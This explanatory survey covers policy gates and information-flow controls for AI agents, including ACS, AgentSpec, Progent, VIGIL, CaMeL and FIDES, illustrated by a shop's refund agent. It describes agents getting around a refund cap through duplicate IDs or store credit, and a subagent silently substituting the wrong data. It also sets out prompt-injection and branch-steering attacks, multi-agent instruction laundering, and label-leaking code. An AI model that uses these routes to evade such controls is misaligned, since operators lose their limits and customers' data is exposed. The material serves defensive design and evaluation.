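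| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Check R1 and R2 |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns a result | Hide parts of an account record from the model |
| `output` | Before the final answer leaves | Withhold another customer's address |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Raise an alarm about an unconfirmed refund (R4) |

A file called the manifest connects the rules to these points. The shop's manifest would name a refund policy, attach it to `pre_tool_call`, specify where ACS can find the tool's name and arguments, and list `pay_refund` in a catalogue of tools. It could also name classifiers to run before the rules, and a service to collect approvals from employees. The rules can be written in Rego, an established policy language, or in Cedar, which AWS developed.

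For each check, ACS puts the call and the facts into a standard policy input. Shortened, the input for the lamp would look like this:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "tool": { "name": "pay_refund" },
  "policy_target": { "value": { "customer": 4417, "amount": 50 } },
  "snapshot": { "refunded_today": 180 }
}
```

The rules evaluate the policy target, which in this case is the arguments of the call. The snapshot contains whatever else the host supplies, such as earlier tool calls, approvals or the day's total. Another field holds the results of any classifiers or judge models.

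ACS then returns one of five verdicts. `allow` lets the call proceed, `warn` lets it proceed with a warning, and `deny` blocks it. `escalate` sends it to a person, and the host has to block the call if there is nobody to ask. `transform` supplies a changed version, such as an email with a card number removed. A transform could also cut the $50 refund to $20, which would satisfy R2 but might be the wrong amount, like the $9 refund that masking produced.

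ACS returns `deny` if an error occurs while it evaluates a policy. Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning the same inputs give the same verdict. Those inputs include the outputs of outside components, such as a judge model, so the verdict can still change if the judge model answers differently the second time.

Microsoft's tests check that versions of ACS for different programming languages return the same verdicts. This is useful for a standard, but the tests don't measure how many violations a policy prevents.

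### Rules about history

ACS keeps no memory between calls. According to Microsoft, any session information a policy uses has to be in the snapshot. This makes decisions easy to reproduce, but it also means that R2 works only if the host counts refunds correctly.

If a bug made the host send `refunded_today: 0` every time, R2 would stop limiting the daily total, just as it would if a field name were mistyped. ACS's telemetry wouldn't show the refund amounts, because it leaves out tool arguments by default to protect personal data. The shop would have to compare the verdicts with its payment records to find the mistake.

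A missing total can cause the same problem. In Rego, a condition that uses a missing value is undefined and doesn't raise an error, so a rule that blocks a refund when the sum exceeds $200 and otherwise allows it would let the refund through. A safer rule allows a refund only if the total is present and the sum is at most $200.

With correct totals, R2 works as follows.

| Proposed refund | Total before | Total if paid | Verdict |
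|---|---|---|---|
| $120 for a kettle | $0 | $120 | Allow |
| $60 for a toaster | $120 | $180 | Allow |
| $50 for a lamp | $180 | $230 | Block |

The host also has to update the total at the right time. If it adds a refund only after the payment goes through, simultaneous requests can exceed the limit, as they can with Agent-C. If it adds the refund beforehand and the payment fails, the customer loses part of the day's allowance. The host can avoid both problems by reserving the amount in one step and releasing it if the payment fails.

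### Three ways to get around the refund cap

The $50 refund can still go through if the rule or the host's facts don't match what the shop meant by R2.

The customer may have two identifiers. Suppose the kettle and toaster are on account 4417, but the customer bought the lamp as a guest, and the shop's system created customer 9032 for that order. The host finds no refunds for 9032 today, so the engine compares $50 with $200 and allows the payment. The shop could link records that share an email address or payment card before it adds up the refunds. But some links will be wrong, and a family that shares a card might have to share one allowance.

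If the shop has one agent for chat and another for email, and each host counts only its own refunds, each agent can pay the same customer up to the $200 daily limit. The customer could then receive $400 in a day without either gate reporting a violation. To prevent this, both hosts should read one ledger. Kaptein and colleagues include a shared record in their definition of a policy for this purpose.

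If the rule covers only `pay_refund`, the agent can still call `issue_credit` and give the customer $50 in store credit. The shop has to decide whether R2 limits only cash or everything of value that a customer receives. If R2 limits everything of value, the rule should list every tool that can compensate a customer, and developers have to update the list whenever they add such a tool.

An honest agent can make these mistakes. If `pay_refund` returns an error, the agent may offer store credit because it is still trying to help the customer.

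### Four designs for the rules

ACS standardises the exchange between host and engine but does not define the rules. AgentSpec, Progent, VIGIL and Amazon's AgentCore each have their own way of writing them.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. R2 could look like this:

```
rule @daily_refund_cap
trigger pay_refund
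check exceeds_daily_cap
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, AgentSpec runs the function `exceeds_daily_cap`. If it returns true, a person has to approve the call. The rule could instead stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. Employees who don't program can read such a rule, but most of the logic is in the function, which a developer writes in Python. The function has to find the day's total, so it can fail in any of the ways described above.

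*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives an agent only the privileges it needs for its current task. A model reads the task and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. For the broken kettle, it might allow `pay_refund` only for customer 4417 and amounts up to $120. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. If an instruction hidden in a support ticket tells the agent to email the account to a stranger, the call fails.

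Progent lets the model propose new rules after each tool result, because the agent may need more privileges as it learns more. But an attacker may have written part of that result, so Progent compares the old and new rules using the Z3 solver, which Agent-C also uses. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval.

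Progent's rules test only the arguments of the current call, but the shop could enforce R2 by tightening the rules after each refund. The limit would fall to $80 after the $120 refund and to $20 after the $60 refund. The solver would accept both changes automatically. Progent guarantees that privileges can't grow without approval, but not that the model will lower the limit, so ordinary code should lower it.

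Progent also assumes that the user is honest and that attacks arrive through tool results. At the shop, the user is a customer, who might ask for a $500 refund on a $20 mug. If a model drafts the policy from this request, the policy could permit the refund. The shop would have to put its own limits in Progent's generic policies, which stay fixed across tasks and take priority over the drafted rules.

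Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, start from skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as "validate the file before deleting the source", but usually nothing enforces them. VIGIL has a model translate these rules into a formal language, and Z3 then checks them against the trace. In simplified notation, R1 would be:

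`prec(open_account(customer=x), verify_identity(customer=x))`

This works like Agent-C's Before form, and the shared *x* requires both calls to concern the same customer. If the pending call breaks the rule, Z3 identifies the call, and the host can block it. Rules that require a later action, such as R4, can only be checked at the end of the run.

VIGIL also converts different forms of the same action into one type of event, so a file read counts the same whether the agent uses a special tool or a shell command. The shop could likewise treat cash refunds and store credit as one event. But VIGIL's language can't compute sums, so the shop would need another check for R2.

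Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, uses a gateway between the agent and its tools as the host and Cedar as the policy engine. AWS made this policy feature generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway blocks every call unless a `permit` rule allows it, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`. It also hides tools that the policy would always deny, so the agent doesn't waste time trying them.

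Cedar rules can combine facts from different sources. In AWS's bulk-discount example, the customer's tier comes from a sign-in token that the model can't change, and the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. Like ACS, Cedar keeps no running total. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes code that runs before Cedar and can add information to the request. The shop could use this code to supply the day's total.

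| System | What a rule describes | A call that no rule mentions | How the shop could enforce R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event, a condition and a response | Runs | A function that looks up the total |
| Progent | Arguments that a tool may or may not receive | Blocked | A limit that falls after each refund |
| VIGIL | The order of events and the values they share | Runs | A separate check |
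| AgentCore | Requests that a user may or may not make | Blocked | A total that other code adds to the request |

Blocking by default would protect the shop if a developer added `issue_credit` and forgot to write a rule for it. It would also stop the agent from using any new tool until somebody wrote a rule for it, and it wouldn't help with a tool that the policy already permits.

### What the evaluations measured

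Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as adding a dangerous shortcut to a system file. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. In two of the 25 categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent hadn't written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. Most of the remaining misses were programs that leak information through side channels. The rules flagged only 3 of those 25 programs.

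On inspection, 58 of the 333 flagged programs were harmless. This doesn't give a false-block rate for ordinary work, because every program came from a risky instruction.

The test with a simulated household robot did include safe tasks, and the robot's success on them fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as breaking objects. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. AgentSpec also prevented violations in all eight scenarios in a driving simulator, though this is a small sample. Evaluating the conditions took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent, compared with a total run time of 25.4 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, compared with 9.8 seconds. If a rule requires a person's approval, the delay depends on how quickly that person answers.

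Shi and colleagues measured how often instructions hidden in tool results made an agent carry out an attacker's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the rules, and the system automatically approved every request for more privileges to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Reviewing requests for more privileges would take little work, since they made up 6% of the updates to the rules.

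Agents using Progent completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it, which suggests that Progent seldom blocked a tool call they needed. Checking a call doesn't require a model, but writing and updating the rules does, and those model calls probably cause most of the delay Progent adds.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, Progent and a judge model on 152 recorded runs, 72 with violations and 80 without. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read each run's whole trace and the skill's documentation.

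| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Miss rate | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 4% | 8 | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 53% | 12 | 15% |
| Progent | 40 | 44% | 47 | 59% |
| Judge model | 48 | 33% | 5 | 6% |

These runs favour VIGIL. Li and colleagues chose violations they could identify from the trace and left out ambiguous cases. They also adapted the competing systems themselves. When a rule depended on earlier events, they gave AgentSpec and Progent the closest approximation that considers only the pending call, although an AgentSpec function can read the trace. Progent's 47 false alarms came from lists of allowed calls that left out harmless commands. This is a problem with blocking by default, but Progent normally gets its list from a specific task, not from a skill's general documentation.

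On benchmarks where a single call usually reveals the violation, the systems were much closer. VIGIL's combined score for precision and recall was 94.2% on AgentDojo, compared with 94.1% for the judge and 91.9% for AgentSpec. On robot tasks it was 96.3%, compared with 96.0% for AgentSpec. The trace therefore seems to matter mainly for rules that depend on history.

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace, including 4.05 seconds for the model to translate the rules and 0.27 seconds for the solver to check them. If the shop translated its rules once and stored them, most calls would be delayed only by the solver's check.

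For AgentCore, AWS says that evaluating a Cedar policy usually takes time proportional to the policy's size, but it doesn't report how many violations or false blocks occurred. Anyone choosing between these systems would have to test each one on the rules they want to enforce.

### Mistakes in hand-written rules

People can write a wrong rule even when the policy is short. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its Cedar rule requires `amount < 500`, which would block a refund of exactly $500. If the shop made the same mistake in R2, a customer with $180 in refunds could not get another $20.

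Solvers can find some errors in a policy before anyone uses it. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member. Nobody can be both, so the rule never permits a refund. In another example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold members, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum members. The second rule overrides the first, so Gold members get no refunds under $500.

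AWS's tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one case, an author adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The exception then applies to fewer orders, so the rule allows more discounts, even though the change looks stricter.

This analysis is possible partly because Cedar has no loops or changing state, so its rules can't contain the unrestricted counters used in Ray's impossibility proof. In Cedar, the day's refund total is a number in the request, so the tool can analyse the comparison with $200. But it can't check whether the host counted the refunds correctly. It also wouldn't find the error in `amount < 500`, because that rule is consistent, even though it differs from what its author meant.

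The shop can catch such errors with a few test calls for each rule. For R2, these should include a total of exactly $200, a total of $201, a missing total, a customer with two identifiers and a payment in store credit.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on manually written policies, which may be wrong or incomplete. It also warns that a malicious tool result could cause Progent to loosen its rules. Using Z3 to compare the old and new rules helps against such loosening if the approver refuses the change, but it doesn't help if the original rules were wrong.

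### Rules that a model drafts

When a policy is long, a model can save work by drafting the rules. In AgentCore, an administrator describes a rule in ordinary language and a model translates it into Cedar. Software first checks that the tools and arguments in the rule exist, then looks for rules that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Any errors go back to the model for correction. AWS says this loop significantly improves accuracy but doesn't report by how much.

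Wang and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for AgentSpec. The rules o1 wrote for the coding agent stopped 87% of the risky programs in new cases. Its rules for the driving simulator prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. The robot results are harder to interpret because they report that the rules stopped 95.6% of risky cases, but also call this figure precision and give recall, the share of risky cases that the rules catch, as 71.0%. The miss rate could therefore be about 4% or about 29%.

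Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow. Its rules against deleting important system files sometimes protected only the files in its examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. One banned all pouring to prevent spills, which stopped the robot from watering plants.

VIGIL's false alarms have a similar cause. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left the word "bulk" out of its rule, and VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also omitted a condition from the rule about customer details that it wrote for Agent-C, and in both cases the solver correctly enforced a rule that was wrong.

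Correct translation also doesn't fill gaps in the original text. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 216 agent runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. In some of these runs, the agent had ignored a clear instruction, while in others the documentation was at fault. For example, NVIDIA's skill set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed computing job, which could become expensive. VIGIL could flag this only because its operators had added a more general rule.

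### Rules that come from the conversation

Some rules apply to only one conversation. A customer might ask the shop to inspect the kettle first, refund it only if it is broken, and cancel the toaster order. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* by Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested a system that turns such instructions into rules automatically.

A model reads the instructions and lists the steps and their required order. Software then tracks whether each step is open, blocked, done or cancelled, and marks it as done only when it receives proof, such as a payment reference. The gate refuses to repeat a completed step unless the user has asked for it again. At the shop, this would help when a customer asks what happened to a refund and the agent mistakes the question for a new request. R2 would allow a second $60 refund, but the gate would refuse it because the record shows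 that the first was already paid.

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B simulated purchasing projects and counted an episode as successful only if the agent handled every request correctly. The model didn't reason before each turn.

| What the agent received | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 38% |
| An accurate checklist of the steps | 55% |
| An instruction for each request, such as "already done" | 84% |
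| The same instruction, with a gate that blocked violations | 98% |

The checklist was always correct, but the model still repeated steps listed as done. When the model reasoned before each turn, the results with instructions and with the gate no longer differed significantly. A gate therefore seems most useful for models that often ignore the checklist.

Errors in the generated rules had little effect in these projects. When a simple program attempted every requested step, the gate succeeded in 99% of episodes using the generated rules and 100% using the true ones. But the instructions listed every step with its own code, which makes them easier to translate than most customers' messages.

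Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from the written policy of a simulated airline help desk. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference for a model with 35 billion parameters that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from ordinary text when to act, the smaller model did worse with the gate than with the conversation alone. The software that interpreted the messages sometimes made mistakes, and the gate enforced them. The shop would face the same risk if a customer wrote "forget about the toaster", which could be meant to cancel a refund, an order or just a complaint.

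## Controlling where data may flow

R3 forbids the shop's agent from sending confidential data to outside addresses. A gate in front of `send_email` receives the recipient and the text, but the text often doesn't show where its content came from. Information-flow control solves this by labelling each piece of data and keeping the label attached as the data moves. Dorothy Denning set out the classical theory in 1976, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes how recent defences for agents extend it.

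### How labels work

A label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether its source is trusted. Software applies labels in three steps.

1. When a tool reads data, the data gets the label of its source.
2. Anything made from labelled data inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it.
3. Before a tool runs, the software compares the labels of its arguments with what the tool may accept.

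Suppose customer 4417 is called Ann. Only Ann and the shop's staff may read her account record. The shop also lets the kettle's supplier read complaints, so her complaint about the kettle has a wider label. If the agent summarises the record and the complaint together, only Ann and the staff may read the summary, because only they may read both sources. The software therefore refuses to email it to the supplier.

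The label check blocks the email however the summary is worded, because it doesn't examine the words. A filter that searches emails for account numbers would let through a summary such as "A regular customer who spends a lot and has complained twice before," which contains no account numbers.

The refund confirmation that R4 requires can still go to Ann because she is a permitted reader. The leak policy from Kaptein and colleagues couldn't make this distinction.

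*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) states the rules formally. If *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the permitted readers of two pieces of data, the permitted readers of anything made from both are *S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>. An email whose text has permitted readers *S* can go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*. The integrity rules treat anything made partly from untrusted data as untrusted, and they allow a tool with serious consequences to run only if the call comes from trusted data.

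The confidentiality rule doesn't prevent prompt injection. It would stop an instruction hidden in a ticket from making the agent send Ann's record to a stranger, but only the integrity rule would stop that instruction from making the agent pay a refund.

Language models make labels hard to track. In ordinary code, software can track which numbers went into a sum, but a model's response may depend on anything in its prompt. The safe assumption is that the response inherits every label in the prompt. An ordinary agent adds each tool result to one growing prompt, so after it reads a single untrusted ticket, everything it writes for the rest of the run counts as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES are two ways to avoid this.

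### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into two models, so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send the supplier a summary of the complaint in ticket 812.

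1. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. It hasn't read the ticket.

```
ticket = read_ticket(812)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the complaint", ticket)
send_email(to="claims@supplier.example", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the ticket in a variable and doesn't show it to the planning model.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the ticket and writes the summary. It can't call tools.
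4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the ticket.
5. Before the email leaves, the interpreter checks the summary's label against the policy. The supplier may read complaints, so the email goes out. If the program had also put Ann's account record into the summary, the interpreter would have refused.

An instruction hidden in the ticket can't add a tool call, because the planning model never reads it and the quarantined model has no tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may decide which of the program's branches runs, but the branches are all fixed before the data arrives. The hidden text can still distort the summary, so the label check is also needed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that a check on origin should work better than string matching against new attacks.

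CaMeL's planning model writes code in advance for tool results it will never see, so it can't work out their format by looking at them, as an ordinary agent can. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of the return format to every tool.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which a model chooses one tool call at a time. After each call, it compares the label of the result with the label of the conversation so far. The model sees any part of the result that wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter. FIDES puts the rest into variables and shows the model only their names. For ticket 812, the model might read the date and the order number but see only a variable name in place of Ann's message.

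The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also read the variable, but then the whole conversation takes on the stricter label, which limits the calls the model can make afterwards.

Alternatively, it can ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and require an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, which constrained decoding enforces. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy may accept an untrusted "yes" where it would reject untrusted text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction.

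| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When it plans | The whole program, before any tool runs | One call at a time |
| What the planning model reads | The request and the tool descriptions | Also any results that don't make the conversation's label stricter |
| How it handles a surprising result | Only through branches written in advance | It can choose a new call |

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated environments, including one for Slack messaging. It pairs these tasks with goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting instructions in the data the agent reads. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

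Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent and FIDES on GPT-4o, with and without label checks before each tool call. The figures are percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Label checks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
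| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The label checks stopped the attacks in both agents, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the tasks that the checks had made impossible. With GPT-4o, averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points instead of 8. FIDES with GPT-4o still scored 34 points below the unprotected agent, although Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest.

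Costa and colleagues arrived at the zeros by counting successful attacks by hand, because AgentDojo sometimes scores an attack as successful when the policy has blocked the call. AgentDojo also comes without labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The shop would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks more than the model itself. In a large public competition where people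 adapted their attacks, every frontier model failed at least some of the time.

These figures come from running CaMeL without any policy on data, so they measure only the benefit of planning before reading. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. With the checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as with the checks off. Turning on similar policies in another system, TypeGuard, reduced the Slack tasks it completed from 15 to 8 of 21, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. The drop in completed tasks therefore seems to come mostly from what the policies forbid rather than from how well any one system implements them.

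Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that a program for the user's task would never include, so planning in advance should be enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 test whether labels add anything. A system with weak label checks can therefore still get a high overall score on AgentDojo.

CaMeL reduces task success even without a data policy. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

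*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compared how many tokens the two designs use on tasks that an agent performs by clicking through desktop programs. CaMeL multiplied token use by 1.88 and FIDES by 29.6, because FIDES resends the full history to the planning model at every step. The plans for these tasks contained about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, so the difference is probably much smaller for a short task such as a refund. Costa and colleagues had also not optimised FIDES for efficiency.

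### Flows that the tracking misses

Labels protect data only while software tracks them, and they can get lost when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads tickets and another that sends email, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent writes "Send this summary to the supplier", followed by the summary. The email agent's planning model treats the whole message as a trusted request and reads the summary, including any instruction that someone hid in the ticket.

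Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with agents that had to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. Text planted in the database led the last agent to also send the summary to an outside address. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents in their benchmark worked the same way.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects an instruction if any part of it depends on a tool result, and the data keeps its labels when it reaches the next agent. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it, and the average success rate on AssetOpsBench fell by only another 3.2 points.

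Labels can also get lost inside a single program. In the courier example from the discussion of hyperproperties, the agent writes "no inspection needed" only when a customer's account shows high spending. CaMeL catches the direct version, in which the email is inside a branch that tests the spending. But Garby and colleagues point out that it misses a roundabout version, based on an example from the 1970s. With the shop's names, it looks like this:

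```
vip = True
ordinary = True
if account.spending > 1000:
    ordinary = False
if ordinary:
    vip = False
if vip:
    send_email(to=courier, body="No inspection needed")
```

If spending is high, the program sets `ordinary` to false and CaMeL labels it confidential. The program then skips the next branch, so `vip` stays true and keeps its public label. If spending is low, the program skips the first branch, so `ordinary` stays public, and the next branch sets `vip` to false. In both cases, `vip` has a public label even though it reveals whether spending is high, so CaMeL allows the email.

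CaMeL's retries cause a similar leak. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again, but the retry code is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on confidential data, so each attempt may reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that data, and enough attempts could reveal a whole record.

FIDES doesn't try to track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools, such as whether it books an inspection. Costa and colleagues argue that a rule strict enough to prevent such inferences would in effect forbid the agent from writing anything public after it has read anything secret.

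Garby and colleagues track data more thoroughly with LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, whose interpreter carries labels through every operation. A machine-checked proof shows that the interpreter misses no flows of this kind, apart from what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. The proof assumes that the shop has labelled its sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

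### Labels that spread too far

Suppose the agent deals with two customers, Ann and then Ben, in the same conversation. The staff may read both customers' records, but each customer may read only their own. Only the staff may read text that draws on both records, so if the agent writes its emails from the full conversation, it can no longer email either customer. An email to Ann might use nothing from Ben's record, but the software can't verify that.

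This spread explains much of the ordinary agent's drop from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack. The shop can limit it by starting a new conversation for each customer, and FIDES limits it by keeping data in variables.

Other researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term label creep for labels that come from inputs with no influence, and tests ways to remove them on AgentDojo. Its method removed more of it than any of seven alternatives, the best of which removed 38.3%. In the test, no call that carried out an attack got past an integrity policy. But the method kept the labels on only almost all of the attack data, so using it means accepting some rate of error in place of a guarantee.

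### Deciding when to remove a label

The shop sometimes has to remove a label. Its average refund for the month depends on hundreds of customer accounts, so the figure inherits their labels and only the staff may read it, but the shop may want to publish it. Removing a confidentiality restriction is called declassification, and accepting untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. The software can't determine from the labels when either is appropriate, so a person has to write a rule.

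*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the field's open problems. FIDES's fixed answers are one attempt at this, since a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text. But several such answers together can reveal private data. Ten yes-or-no answers about an account can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to reveal a balance below $1,000 to within a few dollars. The shop would need to limit how many of these answers leave the system.

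In LLMbda, the program has to state each endorsement explicitly, so an auditor can find them all. Endorsing data changes only its integrity label, so treating Ann's complaint as trustworthy wouldn't make it public. An agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. The LLMbda agent needed endorsement for the tasks that require reading a file and acting on it.

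The planning model writes these endorsements before untrusted data can influence it, but the language doesn't stop it from endorsing too much. The shop could restrict which tools may receive endorsed data, or have an employee approve programs that contain endorsements.

### Tasks that depend on what the data contains

The steps needed to "Summarise ticket 812" are the same whatever the ticket contains, but the steps needed to "Do what the customer asks in ticket 812" depend on its contents. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planner needs a tool's results to choose the next step. It does in 5% of the office tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment.

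CaMeL can handle such tasks only if the planning model anticipates what the data might contain. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failed tasks failed because the program needed an unplanned step. Sometimes a subordinate agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period. The program then continued without detecting the substitution, which an ordinary agent could have noticed.

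A planning model can also plan for too many possibilities. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs of CaMeL, a task told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The program was written before the agent read the file, but whoever wrote the file could still call any tool. Attacks succeeded this way when the policy checks were off.

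This problem affects almost everything the shop's agent does, because its requests come from customers. CaMeL and FIDES, like Progent, treat the user as trusted. If the shop labels customers' messages as untrusted, the integrity rule blocks every refund a customer asks for, but if it labels them as trusted, the rule gives no protection against a dishonest customer.

As a reasonable compromise, the quarantined model could choose from a short list, such as refund, replacement or question. The planner could then act on the choice, and the gates for R1 and R2 could check the resulting call. The confidentiality labels fit the shop much better, because they restrict who receives Ann's data no matter who asked for it.

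### Correct labels on false content

A label records where data came from and who may read it, so a false statement can be correctly labeled. In 1,296 attacked runs, the LLMbda agent failed twice, both times on the same task. The user had told it to read a file and make the payment described there, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file, as the task required, and made the payment. Debenedetti and colleagues had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

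False content can also affect an agent's decision without supplying an instruction. Foerster and colleagues built a fake cookie notice into an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on a website the attacker had chosen. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps already in the plan. Using other models to double-check what was on the screen didn't reliably prevent it.

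At the shop, a program might pay a refund if the quarantined model reports that the customer's photo shows a broken kettle. A dishonest customer could get the refund by sending a photo of someone else's broken kettle. The label would correctly mark the photo as untrusted, but the shop has to accept untrusted photos to pay any refunds for damage.

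## Using a model as judge when a rule needs interpretation

Labels aren't enough to decide every case under R3. Suppose Ann's complaint mentions that she dropped the kettle because her hands still shake after an operation. The shop lets the supplier read complaints, so the label check would allow the agent to forward the whole message, but a sensible employee would leave out the operation. Applying a rule against forwarding such details requires interpreting the text, so the gate needs a person or a judge (a model that decides whether an action breaks a rule written in ordinary language).

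### Google's semantic governance policies

As of November 2026, Google offers such a judge in preview for agents on its cloud platform. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, administrators write the rules in plain English, and a language model interprets them at each tool call.

1. A gateway intercepts the agent's model response when it proposes a tool call, and looks up the rules for that agent.
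2. The judge receives the proposed call, the rules, the list of tools, the user's request and the conversation so far.
3. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. The call has to pass both checks.
4. If it passes, the response continues to the agent. If it fails, the gateway replaces the call with a denial message that gives a reason.

VIGIL and AgentCore have a model translate each rule into a formal language once. Google's judge instead interprets the rule again on every call, so it may make a mistake on one call and not on the next.

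Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's only rule is that quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses until the earnings release, no matter how urgent the request is or how senior the person making it is.

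- The agent emails the results to the company's controller. The judge allows this.
- It tries to email an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account. The judge denies this because it breaks the rule.
- It reads a planning document in which hidden text tells it to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it.

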